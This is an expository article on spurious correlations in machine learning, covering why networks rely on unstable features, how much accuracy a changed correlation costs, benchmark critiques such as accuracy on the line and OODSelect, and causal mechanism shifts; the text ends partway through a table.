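The *learning rate* is the size of the steps in gradient descent. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network at a range of learning rates, in most cases until the networks fitted the training data perfectly. They then tested them on data where the spurious feature was unrelated to the label. Only 2.5% of training images were conflicting in their version of Colored MNIST and in Double MNIST, which shows two digits side by side, one of them spurious. Larger learning rates generally gave higher test accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy over each range of learning rates.

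| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The gain on CelebA, the only natural dataset in the table, is much smaller than most of the other gains. Still, a setting that developers often choose for unrelated reasons can matter as much as a method designed to remove spurious correlations.

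Puli and colleagues had seen a similar effect on CelebA and suggested that large steps stop margins from growing. In their best run, the loss was about 0.4 for both aligned and conflicting examples. Barsbey and colleagues found the reverse on their own data. The average loss was always far lower on aligned examples than on conflicting ones, but the two losses were closer at low learning rates, slightly on Colored MNIST and by a factor of more than a thousand on Double MNIST.

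They propose that networks learn the spurious feature first, and that large steps quickly make the networks' outputs extreme. The network is then confidently wrong about examples that conflict with this feature. These examples come to dominate the average loss, so the next steps mostly correct those errors. Across learning rates, final accuracy rose with the conflicting examples' peak share of the loss. But the learning rate could affect both, so this correlation doesn't show that the extra weight on conflicting examples improves accuracy.

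### Preference for simpler features

Another explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before, and sometimes instead of, complex ones. In a 2020 experiment, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions. Larger networks and ensembles did not reduce this reliance.

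Which feature training picks up first depends on more than simplicity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that training learns the spurious feature faster when βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α appears to be the share of aligned examples. At 90% alignment, the spurious feature would have to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that training favours frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns in natural data tend to be simple. Puli and colleagues add that an early preference doesn't explain why training fails to correct it later.

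Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an answer that yields numerical predictions. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has a fixed part, the bits needed to state the rule, and a part that grows with the number of examples N, the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. A complex rule wins once N exceeds

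(extra bits to state the complex rule) / (bits it saves per example).

Suppose that shape determines the label and that a shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to state than a colour rule (an invented figure). If colour matches the label 90% of the time, the shape rule saves 0.47 bits per example and makes up for its extra length after about 4,300 examples. If colour matches 99% of the time, the shape rule saves 0.08 bits per example and takes about 25,000 examples to do so.

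The theory was tested on coloured digits with small watermarks, with each rule's simplicity estimated from how quickly a network learned it in isolation. Over many settings, the points at which the theory predicted that networks would change their main feature had a correlation of 0.976 with the points at which they did. Because "simple" here means quick for a network to learn, the theory doesn't explain why colour is simple, but it does predict how much data will overcome that advantage.

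The theory also covers cases where more data can make networks rely on unstable features. When the watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns, networks used shape at moderate N and switched to the watermarks at large N. This is an example of the first reason, that with enough data, training finds the best predictor for the training environments, whether or not its features are stable.

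### Feature strength

When two features are perfectly correlated in training, either one gives perfect accuracy, so the training method alone determines which one the predictor uses. Researchers recently measured this bias in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using 37 text features such as language, tone and truthfulness. When they trained a classifier to separate Spanish computer code from English prose and then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the text by language rather than by whether it was code.

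They ran 1,326 such contests, covering 663 pairs of features in both possible pairings. Then, much as chess ratings do for players, they assigned each feature a number, its *feature strength*, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how strongly the classifier favours one feature over the other. They also compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, with a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

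| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly for pairs left out of the fit | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Variance in the size of the preference explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Language was among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect them. For the probe, a feature's strength was roughly the size of the change it made in the average activations. That doesn't carry over well to fine-tuning. The probe and fine-tuning rankings agree only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63), so a feature's strength also depends on the training method. A single strength score per feature also can't explain some results. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones followed mood, but one fine-tuned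 to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones followed confidence.

Adding conflicting examples moved classifiers towards the intended feature, and the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data. This fits poorly with statistical skew, which depends on the share. The researchers designed the experiments and wrote up the results, using AI tools mainly to run the experiments. They are about 80% confident that the overall picture is right, but think it more likely than not that at least one of their many conclusions is wrong.

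### Learned, but given too little weight

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature may still have learned the right one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* revisits the digits paired with vehicles and reports that networks generally do learn the vehicle feature, which can be found in the most important components of what they have learned. The error would then come from how the network combines its features.

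*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced *last-layer retraining* to test this idea. A network's last layer is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. A developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains a new last layer on held-out data in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. If accuracy recovers on examples where the spurious feature conflicts with the label, the frozen layers must already have contained the core feature.

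Later work found that retraining could help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that the procedure had some benefit of its own. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that retraining leads to a better max-margin classifier, but their experiments on four benchmarks went against this. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the new last layer was still far from the max-margin solution, and a group's smallest margin poorly predicted its accuracy. These results are also a reason to doubt that max-margin theory describes real networks at ordinary training lengths.

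They then varied the ratio of conflicting to aligned examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of a network trained entirely on data with the same balance. So most of the reliance on the spurious feature, at least on these benchmarks, seems to come from the balance of the data used to train the last layer.

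Two things limit this conclusion. Hill and colleagues started from networks already trained on large general collections of images or text, so the core features may have come from that earlier training rather than from the biased data. Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks from scratch and found that the learning rate changed how strongly the features feeding the last layer responded to the core feature. The earlier layers can therefore also contribute to the reliance on unstable features.

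Recovery after retraining also doesn't show which of the two reasons explains a predictor's reliance on an unstable feature. In the original coloured digits, ln 9 was the best weight for colour on the training data. On held-out data where colour matches the label half the time, the best weight for colour is ln 1 = 0, while the best weight for shape is still 1.10. Retraining on the held-out data would therefore fix this predictor too, even though its original training had worked correctly.

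## How much accuracy a changed correlation costs

A predictor that relies on an unstable feature loses no accuracy until the feature's relation to the target changes. The size of the drop then depends on how much that relation changes and on the gap between the predictor's accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples.

### The sensitivity of a fixed classifier

Take a classifier that nobody retrains, and let a be the share of aligned examples in an environment. If the classifier's accuracy is A₁ on aligned examples and A₀ on conflicting ones, its overall accuracy is

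accuracy = a A₁ + (1 − a) A₀.

This is a straight line in a with slope A₁ − A₀, so the gap between the two accuracies is the classifier's sensitivity to a correlation shift. For the coloured digits, the slope is 1 for a rule that follows colour and 0 for one that follows shape.

Most classifiers fall somewhere in between. The table compares two invented ones.

| Share of aligned examples, a | Classifier A (95% on aligned, 60% on conflicting) | Classifier B (88% on aligned, 84% on conflicting) |
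|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.85 | 89.8% | 87.4% |
| 0.50 | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 84.2% |

Classifier A's accuracy falls by 3.5 percentage points for every 10-point drop in a, while B's falls by 0.4. A is more accurate when more than about 77% of examples are aligned.

The formula assumes that only a changes, and that the examples within each group stay the same. A new scanner that blurs every X-ray would break this assumption by lowering both accuracies. A stronger version of the spurious feature, such as a more intense colour, would also break it, and could lower A₀ alone. The mix within a group can also change. In CelebA, the aligned examples are blond women and men who aren't blond, and if the classifier does better on one than the other, A₁ depends on their proportions. To account for this, the formula can use a separate accuracy for each combination of label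 and feature, weighted by that combination's share of the examples. Neither version of the formula works when the feature takes a value that never occurred in training, because nobody has measured the accuracy on those examples.

### Worst-group accuracy

A developer can learn little about the slope from average accuracy on a test set from the training environment. When a is 0.95, only one test example in 20 is conflicting. If classifier A got all of these wrong instead of 40%, its average accuracy would drop by 3 points, to 90.3%, and a developer who compared averages would still choose it over B.

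Worst-group accuracy, the measure Puli and colleagues used, would show the difference, because a rare group counts as much as a common one. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses it as the target for when a correlation weakens or reverses after training. If the examples within each group stay the same, no change in the groups' proportions can push overall accuracy below worst-group accuracy, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies.

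However, worst-group accuracy only gives a lower bound on accuracy as the correlation changes, not how quickly accuracy falls. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on every group has the same worst-group accuracy as classifier A but no sensitivity to the correlation, so measuring sensitivity also requires the other groups' accuracies. The measure is also noisy when the worst group is small. With 1,000 test examples and a = 0.95, only 50 examples are conflicting, and the standard error of an accuracy of 60% is about 7 points. Computing worst-group accuracy also requires knowing what the spurious feature is and recording it for each test example.

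### Model size and training data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models are less vulnerable to changed correlations, using 194 publicly available vision-language models. These models learn from images paired with captions, and can then classify a picture without further training by choosing the description that best matches it, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The models came from 16 families and had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets contained between 13 million and 12.8 billion examples.

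The study measured general accuracy on ImageNet and robustness on CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, gender is the only spurious feature. In UrbanCars, the models had to tell city cars from country cars in composite images with two spurious features, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations across models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
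|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to robustness on that dataset. The exact correlations depend on how the descriptions are worded. With another set of 80 templates, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy was 0.19 instead of 0.05.

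Larger models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The individual results show that the average UrbanCars loss comes from the nine comparisons within the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, where the larger model lost an average of 15 points. In the other 17, it gained about 1.5 points on average. The comparisons also overlap, since a single model can appear in several. They support the conclusion that size does not reliably improve robustness, but they don't establish that it generally reduces it.

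Breaking UrbanCars down by group gives a possible reason.

| UrbanCars images | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models tend to be more accurate on aligned images, but this tendency is much weaker on images where both features conflict. Increasing model size therefore raises A₁ more reliably than A₀, which can make the formula's slope steeper. Larger datasets are associated with higher accuracy in every group.

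Curating training data can evidently improve worst-group accuracy, but whether it does depends on the curation method and the spurious feature. The evidence is less clear than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. They compare models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, with models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered one of similar size. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars averages 78.7% for the curated dataset and 54.1% for the unfiltered one, and they attribute the whole 25-point gap to curation. But the models also differ in other ways, and other comparisons in the same results show no such gain on UrbanCars. DataComp-1B is a filtered version of the pool behind CommonPool-1B, and both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, though the filtered version is ahead on CelebA, at 81.1% against 52.7%. MetaCLIP2-2.5B, a curated selection from web-crawl data, averages 49.7% on UrbanCars, lower than the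 unfiltered crawl.

A small controlled experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also suggests that more training data can reduce the accuracy lost when a correlation changes. With 500 coloured digits, ordinary training reached 69.0% accuracy after the colour correlation changed, while a reference model that saw only grey images reached 82.0%. With 2,000 digits, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%, so the accuracy lost by using colour fell from 13 points to 3. This result doesn't carry over to the original Colored MNIST, whose label noise would make such high accuracies impossible.

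### Traces that people can't see

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. Sarridis and colleagues knew which features to vary, but a developer would probably never think to record these traces.

They recompressed the photographs in ImageNet using 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class of object. Each training image got its class's settings with probability p and random settings otherwise. They trained networks at several values of p. As p rose, accuracy increased on test images that had the same association between class and compression. On the original test images, accuracy did not fall noticeably at low values of p, but it dropped at high ones.

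They also measured something close to A₁ − A₀. They classified each test photograph by comparing it with labelled examples under two conditions. In one, only the examples of the right class shared the photograph's compression settings, and in the other, only the examples of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy grew with p. This measurement is cleaner than most because both conditions use the same test photographs, which rules out differences in their difficulty.

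Networks trained on data where compression correlated more strongly with class also became better at detecting other traces, such as resizing and the make of the camera. A correlation with one invisible feature may therefore make a model sensitive to several. In unmodified ImageNet, the association between compression and class is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the accuracy losses at high p show what could happen rather than what is typical of ordinary ImageNet models.

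### Medical images and text

With medical images, researchers more often show that a model relies on a doubtful feature than measure how much this reduces accuracy. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenFlamingo, a family of small open models that take images and text. The researchers asked the models whether skin lesions were malignant, then ranked thousands of visual concepts by how much a small shift in the model's internal activations towards each concept would change the answer.

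Two concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" corresponded to blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. To test this, the researchers drew coloured dots on generated images of skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy for both light and dark skin. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the dots had this effect only for dark skin. The slope for such a model can therefore change with the prompt and the group of patients, even if the weights stay the same. A face or scalp in the background lowered the predicted probability. On chest X-rays, a concept associated with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads ranked among the most influential, but the ranking was the only evidence of its influence.

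These experiments show reliance on the marks but don't show a loss of accuracy. A change in predicted probability affects accuracy only if it changes some answers. Calculating the loss of accuracy at a particular hospital would require the accuracy on marked and unmarked lesions of both kinds, and the share of each at that hospital.

In experiments on language models, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious correlations and tested tools that use a model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or its internal activations to detect made-up facts. It argues that such correlations undermine these tools, so a model's errors may become harder to notice as well as more common.

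### The argument from accuracy on the line

All of these studies chose a suspect feature or planted one. They don't show how often such features do harm in practice, and there is an argument that they rarely do. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on their training distribution and on shifted data, including variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and photographs of wildlife. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy nearly always had higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. When both accuracies are plotted on a suitable scale, the models fall close to a rising straight line. (The scale is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the ends, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about 11 times as much as one from 50% to 51%.)

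The most accurate models generally still outperform their rivals under distribution shift. If their advantage came from spurious features, they should do worse once those features became misleading, so many researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in real data. Benchmark results for training methods also supported this conclusion. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites an influential comparison in which carefully tuned ERM outperformed methods designed to withstand such shifts.

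This is good evidence about how to choose between models for the shifts tested, but it is less informative about how much accuracy they lose. A rising line shows that models keep their ranking after the shift, which they could do even if every model lost 20 points. Collections of models also range from poor to excellent, and an excellent model usually beats a poor one on both aligned and conflicting examples. These differences in overall quality can produce a rising line even if every model has a steep slope.

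### Benchmarks without a reversal

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would expose the problem. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They audit widely used datasets and find that most still show accuracy on the line, so they call these benchmarks "misspecified" as tests of robustness to spurious correlations.

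In the example of the two invented classifiers, A remains ahead of B when the share of aligned examples falls from 95% to 85%, even though A relies more on the spurious feature. B moves ahead only when the share drops below 77%. A benchmark that weakens the correlation only slightly can therefore give the higher score to the model that relies more on the spurious feature.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosing the condition, so a model that relies on the tube will miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. Testing the model at a second hospital would not reveal this failure if that hospital also took most of its images after treatment.

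*Domain Generalization* (2025) supports the reply, arguing that ERM seems hard to beat mainly because most benchmarks consist of photographs under covariate shift, where a single classifier can do well in every environment. Ye and colleagues' estimate of zero correlation shift for PACS, which doesn't depend on comparing models, also supports the reply.

The reply shows that a benchmark with accuracy on the line can't certify that a model is robust, but it doesn't show that reversals are common outside benchmarks. If researchers discard every dataset that displays accuracy on the line, the remaining datasets will contain harmful correlations because they were selected that way, so they can't be used to estimate how common such correlations are. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt correlations. That would produce better tests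 of robustness, but estimating how often harmful correlations occur would require a sample of ordinary deployments.

### Subsets hidden by the average

A second paper with the same lead author argues that harmful correlations also exist within the benchmarks that seem to lack them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced a search method called OODSelect, which looks for subsets of the test data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It works as follows:

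1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the same training environments. The collections ranged from 710 models for online comments to 4,200 for one set of photographs.
2. Measure each model's in-distribution accuracy, and record which out-of-distribution examples it gets right.
3. Fix a subset size S and give every out-of-distribution example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. Starting from some initial weights, use gradient descent to minimise

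   corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ (S − Σ sⱼ)²,

   where the correlation is taken across models and the second term keeps the total weight close to S. The weights end up near 0 or 1, which gives a subset.
4. Choose the subset using 60% of the models, adjust settings using another 20%, and report the correlation for the remaining 20%.
5. Repeat for different sizes, and find the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

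The table lists the results. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue that may be cancerous, VLCS contains photographs of everyday objects and animals, and Terra Incognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

| Dataset | Correlation on all test data | Largest subset found | Share of test data | Correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 |
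| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 |

(For the X-rays, a plot in the same paper gives −0.60 instead of −0.46.)

The X-ray models were trained on four datasets to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. Images without a finding made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the whole test set, so picking more of one class doesn't explain the reversal. The subset did contain more patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs, 68% compared with 61%, and it differed in the proportions of sexes, races and patients with medical devices. These are differences of degree, and none clearly identifies the feature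 responsible.

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is a stronger claim than the correlations support. A correlation of −0.3 or −0.46 means that better models tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, but the best model could still be far from the worst there.

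The percentages are also easy to misread. Suppose a stronger model is 10 points worse than a weaker one on 30% of patients, equally good on 40%, and 15 points better on the remaining 30%. Overall, it is 1.5 points better, but on the first two groups combined it is about 4 points worse. A search for the largest possible subset would return 70% of patients, although the stronger model does worse on only 30%. The 77% for chest X-rays may include unaffected patients in the same way.

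### Whether the search proves spuriousness

Anyone who searches tens of thousands of examples for a surprising pattern should expect to find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues give good evidence that the reversal isn't an accident of the models used for selection, because it also appears in models that played no part in it. It appears with a different strength when those models have a different type of architecture. Random subsets of X-rays don't reproduce the reversal at the larger sizes, where they keep a correlation of about 0.84. Choosing the examples that look least like the training data doesn't reproduce it either.

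But the split was between models, not examples, so the results show only that new models fail on the same X-rays. To show that a similar group exists among the hospital's next patients, one would have to describe the subset by a rule, apply the rule to new patients and check the correlation again.

Even a reversal that holds up could come from wrong labels rather than a spurious feature. In a task with two classes, a wrong label turns every correct answer into a recorded error, so better models would appear to do worse on the mislabelled examples. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at the examples that models most often got wrong, and report correlations near zero. But in their detailed results, the correlation is between −0.30 and −0.44 for the 2,500 to 10,000 hardest X-rays, and about −0.5 for some sets of hard images from Camelyon's hospital 5. For smaller sets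 it is often exactly 0.00, possibly because every model got every example wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. The subsets OODSelect found at those sizes have much stronger reversals, down to −0.99 for X-rays, so hard or mislabelled examples probably explain only part of the effect.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that noisy training data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated. Spurious features can have the same effect, so a negative correlation alone doesn't show which is the cause.

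One of Salaudeen and colleagues' side results is evidence against wrong labels as the explanation for the reversal. Among vision-language models with no specific training on these tasks, those with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If the subsets consisted mainly of mislabelled examples, better models of any kind should have done worse on them. The reversal therefore seems to come from something models learn from these particular training sets, as one would expect of a spurious feature. Salaudeen and colleagues rightly warn that the result doesn't show that vision-language models are robust, because both sets of images may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

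OODSelect doesn't identify the feature. Other AI models gave inconsistent descriptions of how the selected images differed from the training images, including "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs. The Terra Incognita results are more informative. The search left out images like those in training, such as bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, and selected partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. Lighting is therefore a plausible candidate. One can test it directly by comparing how strongly daylight is associated with each species at the training and test locations, or by editing the lighting in the photographs and checking whether the models' predictions change.

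## Mechanism change, and why an unchanged mechanism can look changed

If lighting explains the failures in Terra Incognita, daylight must be associated with species differently at the test locations than at the training locations. Bobcats at the test locations might hunt at different hours, or somebody might have thrown out the blurry night photos. The models would fail in both cases, but the bobcats' behavior would differ only in the first. To tell such cases apart, we need to define what produces each variable.

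### Mechanisms

A variable's *mechanism* is the process that produces it from its direct causes, written as its distribution given all of them. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write each variable as

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for its direct causes (its "parents" in the causal graph), fᵢ is a function and Uᵢ is noise. The noise covers pure chance as well as any influence that nobody measured. If the noise terms are independent of each other, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms P(Xᵢ|PAᵢ). A variable with no causes in the graph has its own distribution as its mechanism.

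A *mechanism change* between environments e and e′ means that P_e(Xᵢ|PAᵢ) ≠ P_e′(Xᵢ|PAᵢ), the definition in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024). Since every variable has a mechanism, "the mechanism changed" is incomplete until one says which. In the coloured digits, shape S influences the label Y, and the label influences colour C, so

P(S, Y, C) = P(S) P(Y|S) P(C|Y).

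Only P(C|Y) differs between training and testing. So the process that gives colour changed, and the one that links shape and label did not.

A predictor that uses both features estimates P(Y|S, C), which is not a mechanism because colour is an effect of the label. The digits can therefore undergo a concept shift while the label's mechanism stays the same.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

Most causal work on distribution shift assumes that mechanisms are independent. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen take this to mean that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both, so P(temperature|altitude) should be similar. A related hypothesis, which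 also appears in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

This applies only when the factors follow the direction of causation. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, prove that if X causes Y and only P(X) changes, P(X|Y) has to change too, provided that every combination of x and y is possible. Write p for the old distribution and q for the new one. If P(X|Y) stayed the same, Bayes' rule would give

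q(x) p(y|x) / q(y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y), and so q(x)/p(x) = q(y)/p(y)

for every x and y. The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both equal a constant. Probabilities sum to 1, so the constant is 1 and P(X) did not change after all.

They illustrate the asymmetry with a child who puts a ball on a sloping track at position X, while two light barriers at the bottom measure its speed Y. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Moving the barriers changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). To change P(Y) while keeping P(X|Y) fixed, someone would have to change both the child's behaviour and the barriers in ways that match exactly.

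However, independence is an assumption that can fail when people respond to events. An epidemic may change who comes to a clinic, and it may also overwhelm the laboratory and so change how doctors diagnose those patients.

### A new process for the spurious feature

A feature's correlation with the target can change for at least four reasons. The coloured digits illustrate one of them, a change in the mechanism that generates the feature. When colour is the only input, this change does not affect P(X), but it changes both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y).

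### A hidden cause becomes more common

Suppose two hospitals record whether each surgical patient lives in a nursing home (X) and whether an infection follows the operation (Y). Neither tests for a resistant bacterium that raises the risk of infection from 10% to 30%. (All the figures in this example and the next are invented.) At the first hospital, 20% of patients carry it, whether or not they live in a nursing home, so everyone's observed risk is

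0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

At the second hospital, an outbreak has raised the share of carriers to 70% among nursing-home residents, who otherwise resemble those at the first hospital. Their risk of infection is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%, while everyone else's is still 14%. Living in a nursing home now predicts infection, although the bacterium is as dangerous as before.

If half of the patients at each hospital live in nursing homes, P(X) is the same at both. P(Y|X) changes, and so does P(X|Y), because nursing home residents make up 50% of infected patients at the first hospital and 63% at the second. If the bacterium had spread equally among all patients, everyone's risk would have risen to 24%. That would be a label shift but not a correlation shift, because living in a nursing home would still carry no information about infection.

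A hidden cause can influence the feature as well as the target. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. Suppose doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Without treatment, 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild cases recover, and treatment raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

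| | 20% of cases severe | 70% of cases severe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 32% | 62% |
| Patients who recover | 75% | 58% |
| Severe cases among the treated | 50% | 90% |
| Severe cases among the untreated | 6% | 37% |
| Recovery among the treated | 70% | 54% |
| Recovery among the untreated | 78% | 65% |

Treated patients do worse than untreated ones in both columns, and the gap widens from about 8 points to 11, even though the treatment always helps everyone equally. Changing the share of severe cases has changed P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y). *When Shift Happens* (2025) makes the general point that a shift in one hidden common cause can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once. Barboza and colleagues add that without data on severity, nobody could establish from these records that the treatment's effect had stayed the same.

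### A change in which cases enter the data

Toss two fair coins many times, and let X and Y be 0 or 1 according to how each coin lands. The four combinations are equally common and the coins are uncorrelated. Now delete every toss in which both coins show 0. The three remaining combinations each make up a third of the data, so both coins have a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9, and

ρ = [1/3 − (2/3)²] / (2/9) = (−1/9) / (2/9) = −0.5.

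If the first coin shows 0, the second must now show 1. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) uses a similar pair of coins to explain *Berkson's paradox*: selecting cases by a common effect of two independent causes makes the causes dependent. For example, a hospital that opened a record only for people with at least one of two unrelated diseases would create a negative correlation between the diseases in its records.

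Here P(X), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all change, but neither coin's mechanism does. Whether selection changes P(Y|X) depends on what it responds to. If a case with input x and target y enters the data with probability r(x, y), then among the cases that enter,

P(y|x, selected) = P(y|x) r(x, y) / Σ_y′ P(y′|x) r(x, y′).

When r depends only on x, it cancels out of P(Y|X), which therefore stays the same. This happened at the clinic where a nurse screened callers by temperature. Likewise, when r depends only on y, P(X|Y) stays the same. In the coin example, whether a toss is deleted depends on both coins, so both conditional distributions change.

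Selection on a variable's effects can also change the distribution of its causes among the selected cases. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, consider a recorded cause W of a variable X, and a dataset that includes a case only if some effect of X exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both P(X|W) and P(W) among the included cases. A shift in a hidden cause of X, if that cause is unrelated to W, changes P(X|W) but not P(W). A change in both therefore suggests selection but doesn't prove it, because P(W) might have changed for another reason.

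### A redefined target

The remaining possibility is that the target's own mechanism changes. Suppose doctors diagnose high blood pressure at readings of 140 or above, and a new guideline lowers the threshold to 130. For readings from 130 to 139, P(diagnosis|reading) rises from 0 to 1.

The correlation also changes for a predictor whose only input is whether a patient is over 60. Among the over-60s, 40% have readings of at least 140 and another 30% fall between the two thresholds, so the guideline raises their diagnosis rate from 40% to 70%. Among younger patients, the figures are 10% and 20%, so their rate rises from 10% to 30%. If the groups are the same size, the older group's share of diagnosed patients falls from 80% to 70%.

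The patients' ages do not change. Barboza and colleagues prove that a change in the target's mechanism does not change P(X) when none of the inputs is an effect of the target. If the inputs included prescriptions that result from a diagnosis, P(X) would change as well.

| What changed | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | P(X\|Y) | Target's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
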